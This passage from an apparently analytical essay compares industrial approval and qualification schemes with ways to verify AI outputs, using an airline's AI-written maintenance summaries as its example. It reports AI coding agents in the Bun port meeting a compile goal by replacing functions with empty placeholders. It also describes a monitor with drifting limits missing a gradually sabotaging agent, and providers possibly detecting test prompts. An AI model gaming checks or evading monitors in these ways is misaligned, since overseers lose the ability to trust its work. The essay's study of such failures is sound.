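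The AIAG nevertheless modelled its software approval process on PPAP. Companies were each developing their own schemes, and the industry risked ending up with dozens, according to AIAG's *Industry Work Group Addresses Need for SW Approval and Change Management*. The AIAG scheduled the resulting guidance manual, CQI-34, for release on 2 January 2025. Omnex's *Comprehensive Overview* summarises a talk about its contents that Greg Alling, who worked on the manual, gave before publication. CQI-34 has 15 requirements, compared with 18 elements in PPAP. The 15 include identifying the software version and supplying release notes. The customer makes one of the same three decisions as under PPAP.

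However, the customer approves a finished version of the software, not a way of writing code. If the same programmers finish another version next month, it needs its own approval. According to AIAG's *Introducing the CQI-34 Software Assurance Approval Process (SwAAP) Manual*, CQI-34 also includes practices for evaluating the quality of software development. A good evaluation is a reason to expect fewer faults in the next version, but it doesn't replace that version's approval. The bracket approval, by contrast, covers a process that goes on to make 200,000 more parts.

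### Updates to approved vehicles

Software also changes after the customer has bought it. Wafa Khourchech, who led the CQI-34 work group, says in AIAG's *CQI-34 Software Assurance Approval Process Work Group* that software "lives on after the product is manufactured", so every update must stay compatible with the product.

For cars, this is also a legal matter. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156*, in force since 22 January 2021, governs software updates to approved vehicle types. The manufacturer assigns an identifier, the RXSWIN, to the software that matters for an approval, such as the steering software. According to the software company itemis, the manufacturer must be able to show at any time which software versions belong to that identifier. The manufacturer must also assess whether each update affects the existing approval or requires an extension, even if a garage installs the update by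 cable.

According to the certification company UL, the RXSWIN can be read from the vehicle. GM's investigators had nothing like this for the ignition switch.

Regulation 156 also requires approval of a process, because the manufacturer needs a certificate for its system of managing updates. The certificate lasts at most three years before it must be renewed (Intecs Solutions, 2021). But the certified process consists of identifying, assessing and delivering updates, so a manufacturer with a valid certificate still has to assess each new piece of code.

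The airline could approve its AI system in the same way, by approving one identified version of the model, instructions and tools and requiring a new assessment after every update. This would protect the airline from a vendor that changes the model without renaming it, but it would not determine whether somebody has to read the summaries.

People already trust ordinary software to produce outputs that nobody checks one by one. A payroll program calculates a different payslip for each employee, and a company might check a few dozen out of thousands. This is reasonable because the same written rules produce every payslip, and a programmer can read and test each rule. So the argument can still hold if its first premise is literally false, as long as something else, such as readable code, connects the checked outputs with the unchecked ones. Nobody can read a language model's rules for summarising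 in this way, so the airline needs another reason to infer from 300 good summaries that the next one will be good.

### When a software tool needs qualification

Engineers write and test aircraft software with tools whose outputs differ with every use, and aviation has a rule for when such tools need qualification. The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, and its companion DO-330 sets out how to qualify a tool. A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step required by DO-178C and nobody verifies its output as the standard specifies. Even an unreliable tool needs no qualification if somebody verifies its output this way.

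The amount of evidence needed to qualify a tool depends on what the tool does and how bad a failure of the aircraft software could be. Tool qualification levels range from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5, the least strict.

| Worst effect of a software failure | Tool's output becomes part of the aircraft software | Tool checks something, and its result also justifies skipping another step | Tool only checks something |
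|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (level A) | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Hazardous (level B) | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| Major (level C) | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Minor (level D) | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A tool that writes code gets the strictest treatment because it can put an error into the aircraft, while a tool that checks code can only miss an existing one. At TQL-5, the user mainly has to state what the tool must do and show that it does it. At TQL-1, the evidence also covers how the developers specified, designed, coded and tested the tool, and the rigour is close to that required for the most critical aircraft software.

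Suppose a team uses an AI system to write code for a level A function. If engineers review and test the code exactly as they would a colleague's, the AI system needs no qualification. If they skip the review because the AI system is usually right, it needs TQL-1. It is hard to see how a large language model could get that, since its developers can't trace its behaviour from written requirements to particular lines of code. In practice, the team has to verify the output. (A trained model that runs on board the aircraft is a different case, for which regulators are preparing separate guidance.)

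An AI system that reviews code written by people would need only TQL-5, or TQL-4 at levels A and B if the team dropped another step because of it. The team would still have to state what the reviewer detects and demonstrate that it does so. That statement has to be specific enough for an engineer to test, such as "finds every division by zero" rather than "finds bugs".

The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, takes a similar approach. It considers whether a fault in the tool could introduce a safety-related error or fail to detect one, and how likely a later step is to prevent or catch that error. The tool needs qualification only if it could cause or miss such an error and confidence in the later steps is medium or low. For less dangerous functions, a record of successful earlier use can count as evidence, which is close to qualification in the manufacturing sense. For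 the most dangerous ones, the standard favours validating the tool itself or developing it to a safety standard.

Under both standards, a team may use AI-written code as long as it keeps checking the code properly, but much of the expected saving comes from checking less. The VDA's draft adds little pressure to keep checking. Suppliers must document compilers, code generators and similar tools with their configuration, which arguably includes AI coding assistants, but the customer receives only the supplier's self-assessment. The record is also less useful for an AI system than for a compiler, because a compiler with the same version and settings normally produces the same program again, whereas an AI system may well write a different one.

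### An AI-written machining program

Suppose the bracket shop asks an AI system to write the program that drills and mills the bracket. The shop runs it and does a first article inspection, as AS9102 would require if a person had written the program.

This is close to the best case for AI-written work. The program is a design, but the shop uses it 5,000 times, and its most likely errors affect every bracket, the kind of error a first article inspection catches. If the inspection costs 400 euros, it adds 8 cents to each bracket. The shop needs to know how often the AI system gets programs wrong only to estimate how many attempts it will pay for.

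Inspecting the first bracket still leaves gaps. A bad program could drive the drill into the clamp before there is a bracket to measure, so the shop should simulate the program first. The program may also contain instructions that the first bracket never triggers, such as a correction for unusually thick sheet or a drill change after 400 holes. Somebody has to read or test those separately.

The arrangement also depends on the shop keeping the program. If the AI system wrote a new one for every bracket, each would be a changed process under AS9102, and inspecting one bracket would save no later inspections, just as with an order for a single bracket. The airline can reuse a program for part of its work. If the aircraft's registration always appears in the same field of the report, an AI system can write a short program that copies it into the summary. Staff can test the program once and run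 it on all 10,000 reports. A program like that can't find every defect described in a mechanic's free text.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A machine can fully check some mathematical outputs even though each one is different. Lean is a language in which mathematicians write proofs as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, and OpenAI concedes that some of the results without one could contain issues.

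Checking a proof in Lean is output verification, so nobody has to qualify the model that wrote it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) makes the same point about unsupervised runs, where readers need to trust only the checker, not the model's reasoning. Even if the model failed on nine problems out of ten, the proofs that passed would be just as sound. In aviation's terms, the tool that needs scrutiny is Lean's kernel, because it could miss an error. Its developers keep it small so that people can audit it.

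OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that such claims about the process should count as unverified until others can replicate them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. A proof that the kernel accepted would still be valid even if OpenAI were wrong about the prompts.

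But the kernel "only checks proofs, not statements", as *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts it. Someone could prove in Lean that every bracket with a hole both larger than 10.05 mm and smaller than 9.95 mm is perfect. The proof would pass, because no such bracket exists. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a 2026 audit that found hundreds of defects in collections of Lean test problems, including statements that are true only because nothing can meet their conditions. The checker therefore can't establish the second premise, that the requirements are complete.

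Reading the statements takes much less work than reading the proofs. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured the statements in one release of AI-written results. Twelve files contained 38 theorem statements and 56,901 bytes of text, perhaps 20 to 25 printed pages. They also contained 218 definitions written for these results, even though Lean's shared library was available. An error in a definition changes what a theorem means, so a reader who knows the field has to check the definitions too. In another project, *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), AI agents wrote all the Lean code. People, including an author of the paper that contained the original proof, then audited the main theorem and every definition it relied on.

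Passing the kernel is also weak evidence that the paper that comes with the code is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true theorem with a faulty proof and asked for the proof in Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot returned a Lean proof with the right factors, and it passed even though the written proof was wrong.

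Bastounis and his co-authors found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. For one estimate, the paper needs control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. This is like shipping a bracket with the inspection report for a different one, where both may be good but only one has been measured. The Lean proof is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check that step separately.

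### The port of Bun

Most code has no equivalent of the kernel, so programmers rely on tests. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents in May 2026 to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. The original had 535,496 lines of code in 1,448 files, and the translation took 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the AI model he used.

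The order of events resembles a careful production launch. Sumner and the AI system first wrote a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. He tried the procedure on three files before running it on all of them. When an error recurred, he changed the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. For example, when he told the agents to get the code to compile, they did so partly by replacing functions with empty placeholders. He added a rule for the reviewers, and the problem stopped within hours.

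However, he didn't use the trial as grounds for checking less. The whole program went through several checks:

| Check | What it covered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI reviewers for each AI author | Every line, looking only at the changes | Same model as the author |
| Rust compiler | All the code, with about 16,000 errors to fix at one stage | Can't tell whether the program does the right thing |
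| Bun's existing tests | About 1.39 million individual checks on one Linux system | Only behaviour that someone had thought to test |
| Sumner's own reading | "A lot of the code", beside the original | Not all of it |

The tests were probably the strongest evidence, because they were written before the translation and didn't depend on the language of the code. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any, and he merged the new code only once they all passed on six platforms. The AI reviewers were less independent. They didn't see the author's reasoning, which helps, but two copies of one model may misread a line of Zig in the same way.

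Even so, 19 known faults got through, all since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In Zig, the instruction inside an "assert" check always runs. The similar-looking Rust command is removed from the version that users get, and on one line this also removed a necessary step. The version for developers worked correctly, so a test on that version would have passed every time, as Volkswagen's cars did when tested under the wrong conditions.

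Nineteen faults is a low number for a program of this size, though the count comes from the developer and includes only faults that somebody found. The new version has also had heavy use. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code has run on it since June, and Willison (2026) independently confirmed that the released tool contains the Rust code.

The port is good evidence that AI-written code can pass demanding checks, but only weak evidence that the checks could be left out. It was also closer to production than most programming is, because the Zig code served as the drawing and the agents had to reproduce its behaviour. A team that asks for a new feature has no earlier version to compare it with, and may have to write the tests itself. The VDA would still treat such a port as a significant change, because it counts the programming language as part of a software product's "form". A supplier that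 translated its brake software would therefore have to involve the customer even if it believed the behaviour was identical, and the vanishing step in Bun suggests this rule is sensible.

### Narrow tasks as part families

A defender of approval could reply that customers already approve parts that aren't identical. A supplier can cover many similar brackets with one failure analysis, and the airline could treat its summaries as one family in the same way.

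The VDA defines a product family as products that have the same product characteristics and are made with the same processes and equipment. For variants of a product, such as one door panel in several colours, the supplier chooses a master and uses it to prove everything the variants share. It then separately proves what is specific to each variant. When it adds a colour later, it refers to the first approval and tests only the new part.

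In the airline's summaries, the layout and the aircraft's registration are shared characteristics, but the list of defects is specific to each report. The planners need that list most, and the VDA's rule, taken literally, would require someone to check it every time.

The reply is stronger if the airline narrows the family, for example to typed reports of fewer than 100 words about a single defect. Summarising these reports is much the same job each time, and an error probably has a cause that would show up in other reports too. The airline can also check whether a report fits this description before it releases the summary, and send all other reports to a reader. Without such a check, it would not know whether the reports it receives belong to the family.

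The sample also has to include enough of each kind of report in the family. Suppose staff read 300 summaries without finding an error, 285 of them from short reports and 15 from long ones with several defects. The upper limit on the failure rate is about 1% for the short reports and 18% for the long ones. If 500 of the month's 10,000 reports are long, as many as 90 of their summaries could be bad. The airline could reasonably stop reading every summary of a short report and keep reading the summaries of long ones.

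Which similarity defines the family also matters. Most of the known faults in Bun's translation involved particular expressions that change meaning between Zig and Rust. The 1,448 files looked like one family because the same agents translated them all with the same guide, but a trial on three files could not test an expression that none of them contained. It would have been better to list the expressions that change meaning and test an example of each.

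## Specifying, measuring and fixing an AI system

If the airline narrows its family to short, similar reports, each good summary is better evidence that the next will be good. The airline still needs requirements that someone can check, a reliable way to tell good summaries from bad ones, and an AI system that doesn't change after approval.

### Numbering one summary

Suppose a mechanic reports that a pipe bracket in the left wheel well had cracked at the hole, and that he fitted a new one, part number PB-1040-1. A nearby clamp is worn but within limits, and someone should look at it again within 200 flight hours. He adds that the pipe seems to shake more than on other aircraft. The AI system returns two sentences, one about the bracket and one about the clamp. An inspector who ballooned this summary like a drawing might list these characteristics:

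| No. | Requirement | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right aircraft registration | A program compares it with the field in the report |
| 2 | Part number copied correctly | A program looks for the same number in the report |
| 3 | No more than 60 words | A program counts them |
| 4 | Right deadline for the clamp | A reader, or a program if mechanics use a fixed format |
| 5 | Finished and outstanding work not confused | A reader compares the two texts |
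| 6 | No defect added | A reader traces each statement back to the report |
| 7 | Every reported defect included | A reader lists the defects in the report and looks for each |
| 8 | Nothing important left out | No agreed method |

Programs can check the registration, part number and length on all 10,000 summaries, so the airline doesn't need to check these by sampling. But if a report mentions two parts, a program can't check whether the summary matches the part number to the right one. Requirements 4 to 7 need a reader, but two careful readers would usually agree on whether a summary meets them.

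Requirement 8 is the difficult one. A summary that omits the remark about the shaking pipe meets all the other requirements, because the remark doesn't report a defect or set a deadline. But the shaking may explain why the bracket cracked. If the planner never sees the remark, nobody investigates the pipe, and the new bracket may crack too. Whether the omission counts as a nonconformance is an engineering judgment about this aircraft, and two engineers could disagree.

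The airline could replace requirement 8 with narrower rules, such as "include any remark about a possible cause", which would cover the remark about the shaking pipe. But somebody has to think of each rule, and next month's important remark may be about something else. So the airline can write rules that someone can check, but it can't be sure they cover everything the planners need. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which proposes a way to profile models for particular applications, likewise finds no hard test for the quality of a free-text answer.

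*Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (Albertini, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) begins by turning a vague need into a limit, so "must not miss many fraudulent cases" becomes "must catch at least 95% of fraud". In one case study, a system estimates the free deck space on an oil platform from photographs. An expert works out a tolerance for each image by hand, and the system passes if at least 70% of its estimates fall within tolerance. An engineer at the airline could do something similar for a test sample by writing down what each summary must contain before seeing it. This is probably the best available way to test requirement 8, though it doesn't check the summaries outside the sample.

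The same paper adapts Cpk to AI systems. Its index is the distance between the measured performance and the limit, divided by the distance between the measured performance and the end of its confidence interval nearer the limit. Suppose the airline wants at least 95% of summaries to be good and finds 960 good ones in 1,000. The index is about 0.8, which Albertini and colleagues would call unacceptable. With 9,600 good ones in 10,000, it is about 2.6, or "excellent", although the AI system is no better and 4% of its summaries are still bad. The index is useful for measuring how sure the airline can be that it has met its limit, but someone used to the Cpk of a drill could badly misread it.

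### AI graders as gauges

A person or an automated system has to apply the requirements. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025), on monitoring AI in medicine, includes as one of its measures the share of factual errors that human experts find in sampled outputs. It lists AI graders as an automated alternative. An AI grader is a language model instructed to judge another model's output, and it costs far less than an engineer. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that AI graders can approximate human ratings when the criteria are well defined, but that researchers have not studied AI graders enough on less defined criteria. This is moderately encouraging for using AI graders to check requirement 7, but not very encouraging for requirement 8.

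A factory would put a new gauge through measurement system analysis, which starts by checking whether repeated measurements of the same part agree. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of AI models for the German public sector, did this check on one AI grader, GPT-4o mini, by having it score 200 items from each task ten times. The 95% intervals around the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. This is narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between models ranked next to each other.

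*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) recommends checking a grader's consistency under different wordings of its instructions before comparing its scores with people's. One of the paper's measures is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality. At a value of 0.7, measurement error would account for 30% of the variation, well above the usual 10% target for a gauge.

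A consistent grader can still be wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, cite the AIAG's measurement manual and treat AI graders as a measurement system. On each of five benchmarks, a panel of AI graders chose between two answers, and the majority decided. The researchers compared the decisions with the benchmarks' own labels:

| Benchmark | What it covers | Graders | Majority wrong | Majority wrong on the "safest" half |
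|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot-Arena | Which answer people prefer | 17 | 34% | 20% |
| HaluEval | Invented content | 6 | 19% | 8% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions | 17 | 23% | 6% |
| LLMBar | Following instructions | 5 | 37% | 24% |
| LLMEval² | Following prompts, on several dimensions | 5 | 21% | 16% |

Random guessing would be wrong half the time. Some of the errors on Chatbot-Arena may be differences of taste. None of the labels come from experts checking work in their own field, so the figures are only a rough guide to maintenance summaries. HaluEval is the closest match to the airline's requirement that a summary add no defects.

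These error rates are surprisingly high for panels this large. If 17 graders were each wrong on a quarter of the items, independently of one another, their majority would be wrong only about 1% of the time. To reach the 23% in the MMLU row, independent graders would each have to be wrong about 41% of the time, hardly better than guessing. More likely, the graders fail on the same items, because those items are hard or because the models share a bias. Ba and colleagues warn that graders may have overlapping training data and similar preferences, so their agreement confirms little, as with operators who share a badly calibrated gauge.

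The remedy is to estimate which decisions to distrust, without knowing the right answers. The graders judge the items again after a change that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the order of the two answers. A decision counts as risky if the panel is nearly split, if a grader's confidence differs from what the other graders' verdicts predict, or if verdicts shift after the change. The last column of the table covers the half of the items with the lowest risk. On HaluEval, accepting only these decisions cut the error rate from 19% to 8%, but a person would still have to read the other half.

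How useful such a grader is to the airline depends on what the airline uses it for. Suppose 2% of the summaries are bad and the grader judges 80% of both the good and the bad ones correctly. Of 10,000 summaries, it flags 160 of the 200 bad ones and 1,960 good ones. The airline may accept letting the other 40 bad ones through if staff then have to read only 2,120 summaries instead of 10,000.

The same grader is a poor gauge of the failure rate. It flags 21.2% of the summaries when 2% are bad. If the true rate doubled to 4%, it would flag 22.4%. If the true rate stayed at 2% but the grader wrongly flagged 21% of the good summaries instead of 20%, the share flagged would rise by almost as much. The airline would have to know the grader's error rates very precisely before it could infer anything from a small change in that share.

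The airline could measure them with planted errors. Staff would take 200 summaries that engineers have approved, delete the mention of one defect from half of them, and count how many of these omissions the grader catches and how many unaltered summaries it flags. Real omissions may be harder to spot than planted ones, so some test cases should come from the AI system's own past mistakes. The airline would have to repeat the test whenever the grader changes, for the same reason that AS9102 lists a new inspection method as a trigger for another first article inspection. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes a similar audit of eight AI graders, covering accuracy, sensitivity to the order and length of answers, and how often the graders make the same errors.

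### What surrounds the model

To keep an AI system the same, the airline has to hold more than the model constant.

| Part of the system | In the airline's case | How a change could spoil a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One dated version, not "latest" | Any characteristic could change |
| Instructions | The text that tells the model what to include | A new request for brevity costs a defect |
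| Tools | A lookup in the parts catalogue | A failed lookup leaves a part unnamed |
| Settings | Degree of randomness, maximum length | A shorter limit cuts off the last defect |
| Retrieved documents | Manual pages supplied with each report | An old page gives a superseded part name |
| Serving software and hardware | Usually the vendor's | Garbled text or lost tool calls |

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends also recording the provider, the numerical precision, the device and the batch size (how many requests the computer processes together). Customers who use a model over the internet typically can't control the precision, according to the paper. The documents a model receives need the same care as the model itself. *Beyond Leaderboards* keeps retrieval fixed when it compares models, because otherwise a tester can't tell whether a model is better at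 answering from documents or received better documents.

The software used to run a model affects its output more than one might expect. Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its model Kimi K2, the numbers that make up the trained model, so any company can run it. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's own service using vLLM, a popular program for running models. The test sent 4,000 requests and counted successful tool calls, which are the model's structured requests to use a program such as a catalogue lookup. Moonshot's service produced 1,286 successful calls, while the same model on vLLM produced 218.

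The engineer found several causes, all outside the weights. vLLM left out a marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued in plain text instead of calling a tool. It also converted empty messages into a form that put stray brackets and quotation marks in the prompt. And it discarded some valid calls because their labels differed slightly from the official format, whereas Moonshot's service corrects the labels in earlier messages beforehand. After fixes, the count rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 further calls still failed validation. Moonshot's service had no such failures, because an extra component stops the model from calling tools the request doesn't offer.

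Changing the host was like putting the same drill in a different machine. If the airline had qualified its system on Moonshot's service and then moved to a cheaper host, it could have lost most of its catalogue lookups even though the model's name, version and instructions stayed the same.

### Same input, different output

An AI system may not give the same summary twice, even when nothing has changed. Some of this variation is deliberate, because models normally choose each next word partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero removes that randomness by making the model always choose the most probable word. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports that one model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, still produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared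 78 times.

All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens (words or word fragments). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Once two answers differ by a word, everything after it can differ too.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1,238 and rounds to 1,240. A language model performs many such additions, and its serving software may order them differently depending on the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. So the wording of the airline's summary can depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment.

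Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the change raised the time for 1,000 short answers from 26 to 42 seconds, though little effort had yet gone into optimising it.

This variation alone is not a reason to refuse approval. Drills vary too, and "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both true. Removing the variation would not make the summaries better, since a perfectly repeatable system could leave out the same defect 1,000 times. Repeatability mainly helps the airline detect changes. If the same report always produces the same summary, a single different word proves that something in the system has changed. Without repeatability, the airline has to decide whether a difference is larger than ordinary variation, which takes many outputs and a statistical test.

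### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in how the company ran its Claude models that made some answers worse in August and September 2025. From 5 August, the company's systems sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed requests across servers increased this share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Anthropic's coding tool in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

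Two more faults followed in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or caused obvious errors in code. The other made some servers exclude the most probable next word. Engineers had worked around a similar problem in December 2024. They removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, but this exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had been hiding.

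Anthropic tests its models regularly, and engineers try changes on small groups of users first. Its evaluations still missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. User complaints led to the investigation, but the company at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It now plans to run evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use.

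The airline would have struggled to notice as well. If it read 50 random summaries in a week when 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server, the chance that any of the 50 had been affected would be only one in three, and an affected summary might still be fine. The average also doesn't show differences between customers. Routing was "sticky", so once a request reached the wrong server, its follow-ups probably did too.

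Anthropic's engineers knew they had changed the load balancing and the code, but they didn't expect the changes to affect quality. A bracket shop makes the same kind of mistake when it starts making a hole on a new machine and reuses the old coating result. A contract that requires the vendor to report changes would help only with changes the vendor thinks are worth reporting.

### Checking what the provider runs

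Outsiders can test whether a provider still serves the same model. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin collect outputs from the service and from a reference copy, then measure how much the two sets differ. The test estimates how large a difference chance alone would produce by pooling the two sets and splitting them at random many times. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the best version had a median 77% chance of detecting a range of alterations. They applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

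*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found limits to this method. When a provider ran a smaller model at lower precision to save money, the chance of detection stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%. Different serving software could also make unaltered copies of the same model look different. That is a false alarm for someone trying to catch a cheating provider, but it might be a useful warning for the airline, because a change of serving software can also ruin a summary.

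The airline may also lack a reference copy, since many vendors keep their weights secret. It can instead compare the service's current outputs with earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the letter "x" every hour and asks for one token back, along with the probabilities the model gave the leading candidates. These probabilities vary from hour to hour even when the model stays the same, but a change to the model shifts their averages. In laboratory tests, the method detected changes as small as a single step of further training. It would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the test by Gao's team.

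Over more than four months, the researchers watched 189 services from ten providers and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. The rate for Fireworks was 2.2, while OpenAI had no suspected changes on 19 services. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with public weights, where a customer might expect the most stability. Nobody has confirmed the changes. Two providers didn't answer, and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

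Chauvin and colleagues' method works only on the roughly 23% of services that return probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output text. It looks for inputs for which the model is about equally likely to give either of two outputs, so that a tiny change in the model noticeably alters how often each appears. The researchers tried it on 131 services.

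None of these tests can show whether the airline's summaries have got worse. A provider could also detect the test prompts and answer only those with the approved model, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. Chauvin's team mentions this possibility but thinks the damage to a provider's reputation from being caught would deter it.

Moonshot took a more practical approach after finding that Kimi K2's performance was "inconsistent across API vendors" (Moonshot AI, *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, 2025). Its verifier runs a fixed set of prompts on another company's service and compares the tool calls with those from the official service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a later version with six checks. One confirms that the provider enforces the right settings, since wrong settings explained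 many of the early complaints. Another uses mathematics problems with very long answers, which expose memory faults and losses of precision that short tests miss. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. This is close to a first article inspection of an installation, because it tests what the installation does, feature by feature, and a failure gives the provider some idea where to look.

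### Control charts for language models

A control chart would let the airline watch for changes between these checks. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reports that commercial monitoring tools mostly compare recent outputs with earlier ones, using standard tests for a shift in distribution. The alarm rule in Chauvin's study looks more like Shewhart's. It compares each day with the day before and raises an alarm when the difference is at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. Shewhart's usual threshold of three standard deviations would raise far too many alarms across 189 services checked every hour.

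*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) applied the charts to a simulated group of five AI agents that learned by questioning each other. The answers to 10 of their 50 questions changed over time. With limits fixed early on, the chart gave repeated false alarms as the agents picked up new answers. Recalculating the limits from the latest 200 steps largely stopped the false alarms. But when one agent shifted over 800 steps to answering with a useless phrase, the limits drifted with it, and the chart mostly missed the change while the other agents became less accurate. The same sabotage over ten steps set off the alarm at once. Schaeffers warned about moving limits in factories for the same reason, and Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off between raising false alarms and missing gradual changes.

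The airline can mostly avoid it by using a system that doesn't learn from its work, in which case fixed limits are appropriate. Suppose staff read 200 summaries a week, which takes 20 hours, and normally find 2% bad. With the usual limits, the chart would signal at ten or more bad summaries in a week. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the chart would take three or four weeks on average to signal.

The chart would also change if the reports became harder to summarise, even if the AI system stayed the same. This could happen because of a hard winter or a new form. To distinguish a change in the reports from a change in the system, the airline needs a fixed audit set, say 300 stored reports, each with a list of what its summary must contain. If results on the audit set get worse, either the system or its grader has changed.

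A clean audit can also be misleading. If the airline checks 300 reports before and after a change and treats the two runs as independent samples, it would miss a doubling from 2% to 4% about 70% of the time. Comparing the two summaries of each report side by side would improve on that. A finding of no change means little without the size of the largest change that could still be hidden. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which measures changes in tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests, gives this figure when it detects nothing.

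### A trigger list for the airline

AS9102's list of events that require a new evaluation translates fairly well. A draft for the airline might be:

| Event | New evidence before summaries go out unread again |
|---|---|
| New model version or vendor | Full: every characteristic, on the audit set and on current reports |
| Any edit to the instructions | Full |
| Change to settings, serving software or hardware | Audit set, compared with the previous run |
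| Change to the parts catalogue or manuals | Audit set, plus reports that mention the changed parts |
| Alarm from a change test or control chart, with no explanation | Audit set, as if the vendor had announced a new version |
| New aircraft type, report form or language | Read every summary of the new kind until there is enough evidence |
| New grader, or a new version of it | Planted errors and a comparison with engineers |
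| Serious error found by a planner | Find the cause, fix it, and reread similar summaries since the last good check |
| Three months without any of these | Audit set |

The row for unexplained alarms has no counterpart in AS9102. A shop normally knows which machine it is using, whereas the airline may learn of a change only from its own measurements. Even the instructions can change without the customer knowing. Chauvin's team lists three incidents in 2025 in which users of the chatbot Grok on X received a version with altered standing instructions. xAI, which makes Grok, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

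The list requires more full inspections than a bracket shop would do. The shop can reuse the hardness result after changing a drill, because it knows which steps affect which characteristics. Nobody can trace how an added sentence affects a language model's output in the same way. A request for shorter summaries could change which defects the model leaves out, or how it states deadlines. Inspection results can still be reused for anything that a separate program produces, such as the registration copied from its field, because an edit to the instructions can't affect it.

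*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* advises rerunning an audit set after any change of provider, model version, precision or settings, and pausing or going back to the old version if reliability falls materially. The airline can go back only if the vendor still offers the old version, so the contract should cover continued access to it. The airline should also replace part of the audit set from time to time. If staff keep adjusting the instructions until the system handles the same 300 reports correctly, good results on those reports become weak evidence about any others.

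At six minutes a summary, reading the full audit set takes about 30 hours, while reading every summary would take 1,000 hours a month. The airline could therefore re-qualify the system every month and still avoid most of the reading.

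## Judging unchecked AI outputs from a sample

Rereading the audit set every month would cover only 300 stored reports, while the planners work from 10,000 new summaries. To release most of those summaries unread, the airline has to assume that the AI system writes checked and unchecked summaries the same way, that its failures follow a stable pattern, and that the records are true.

### How far a clean sample reaches

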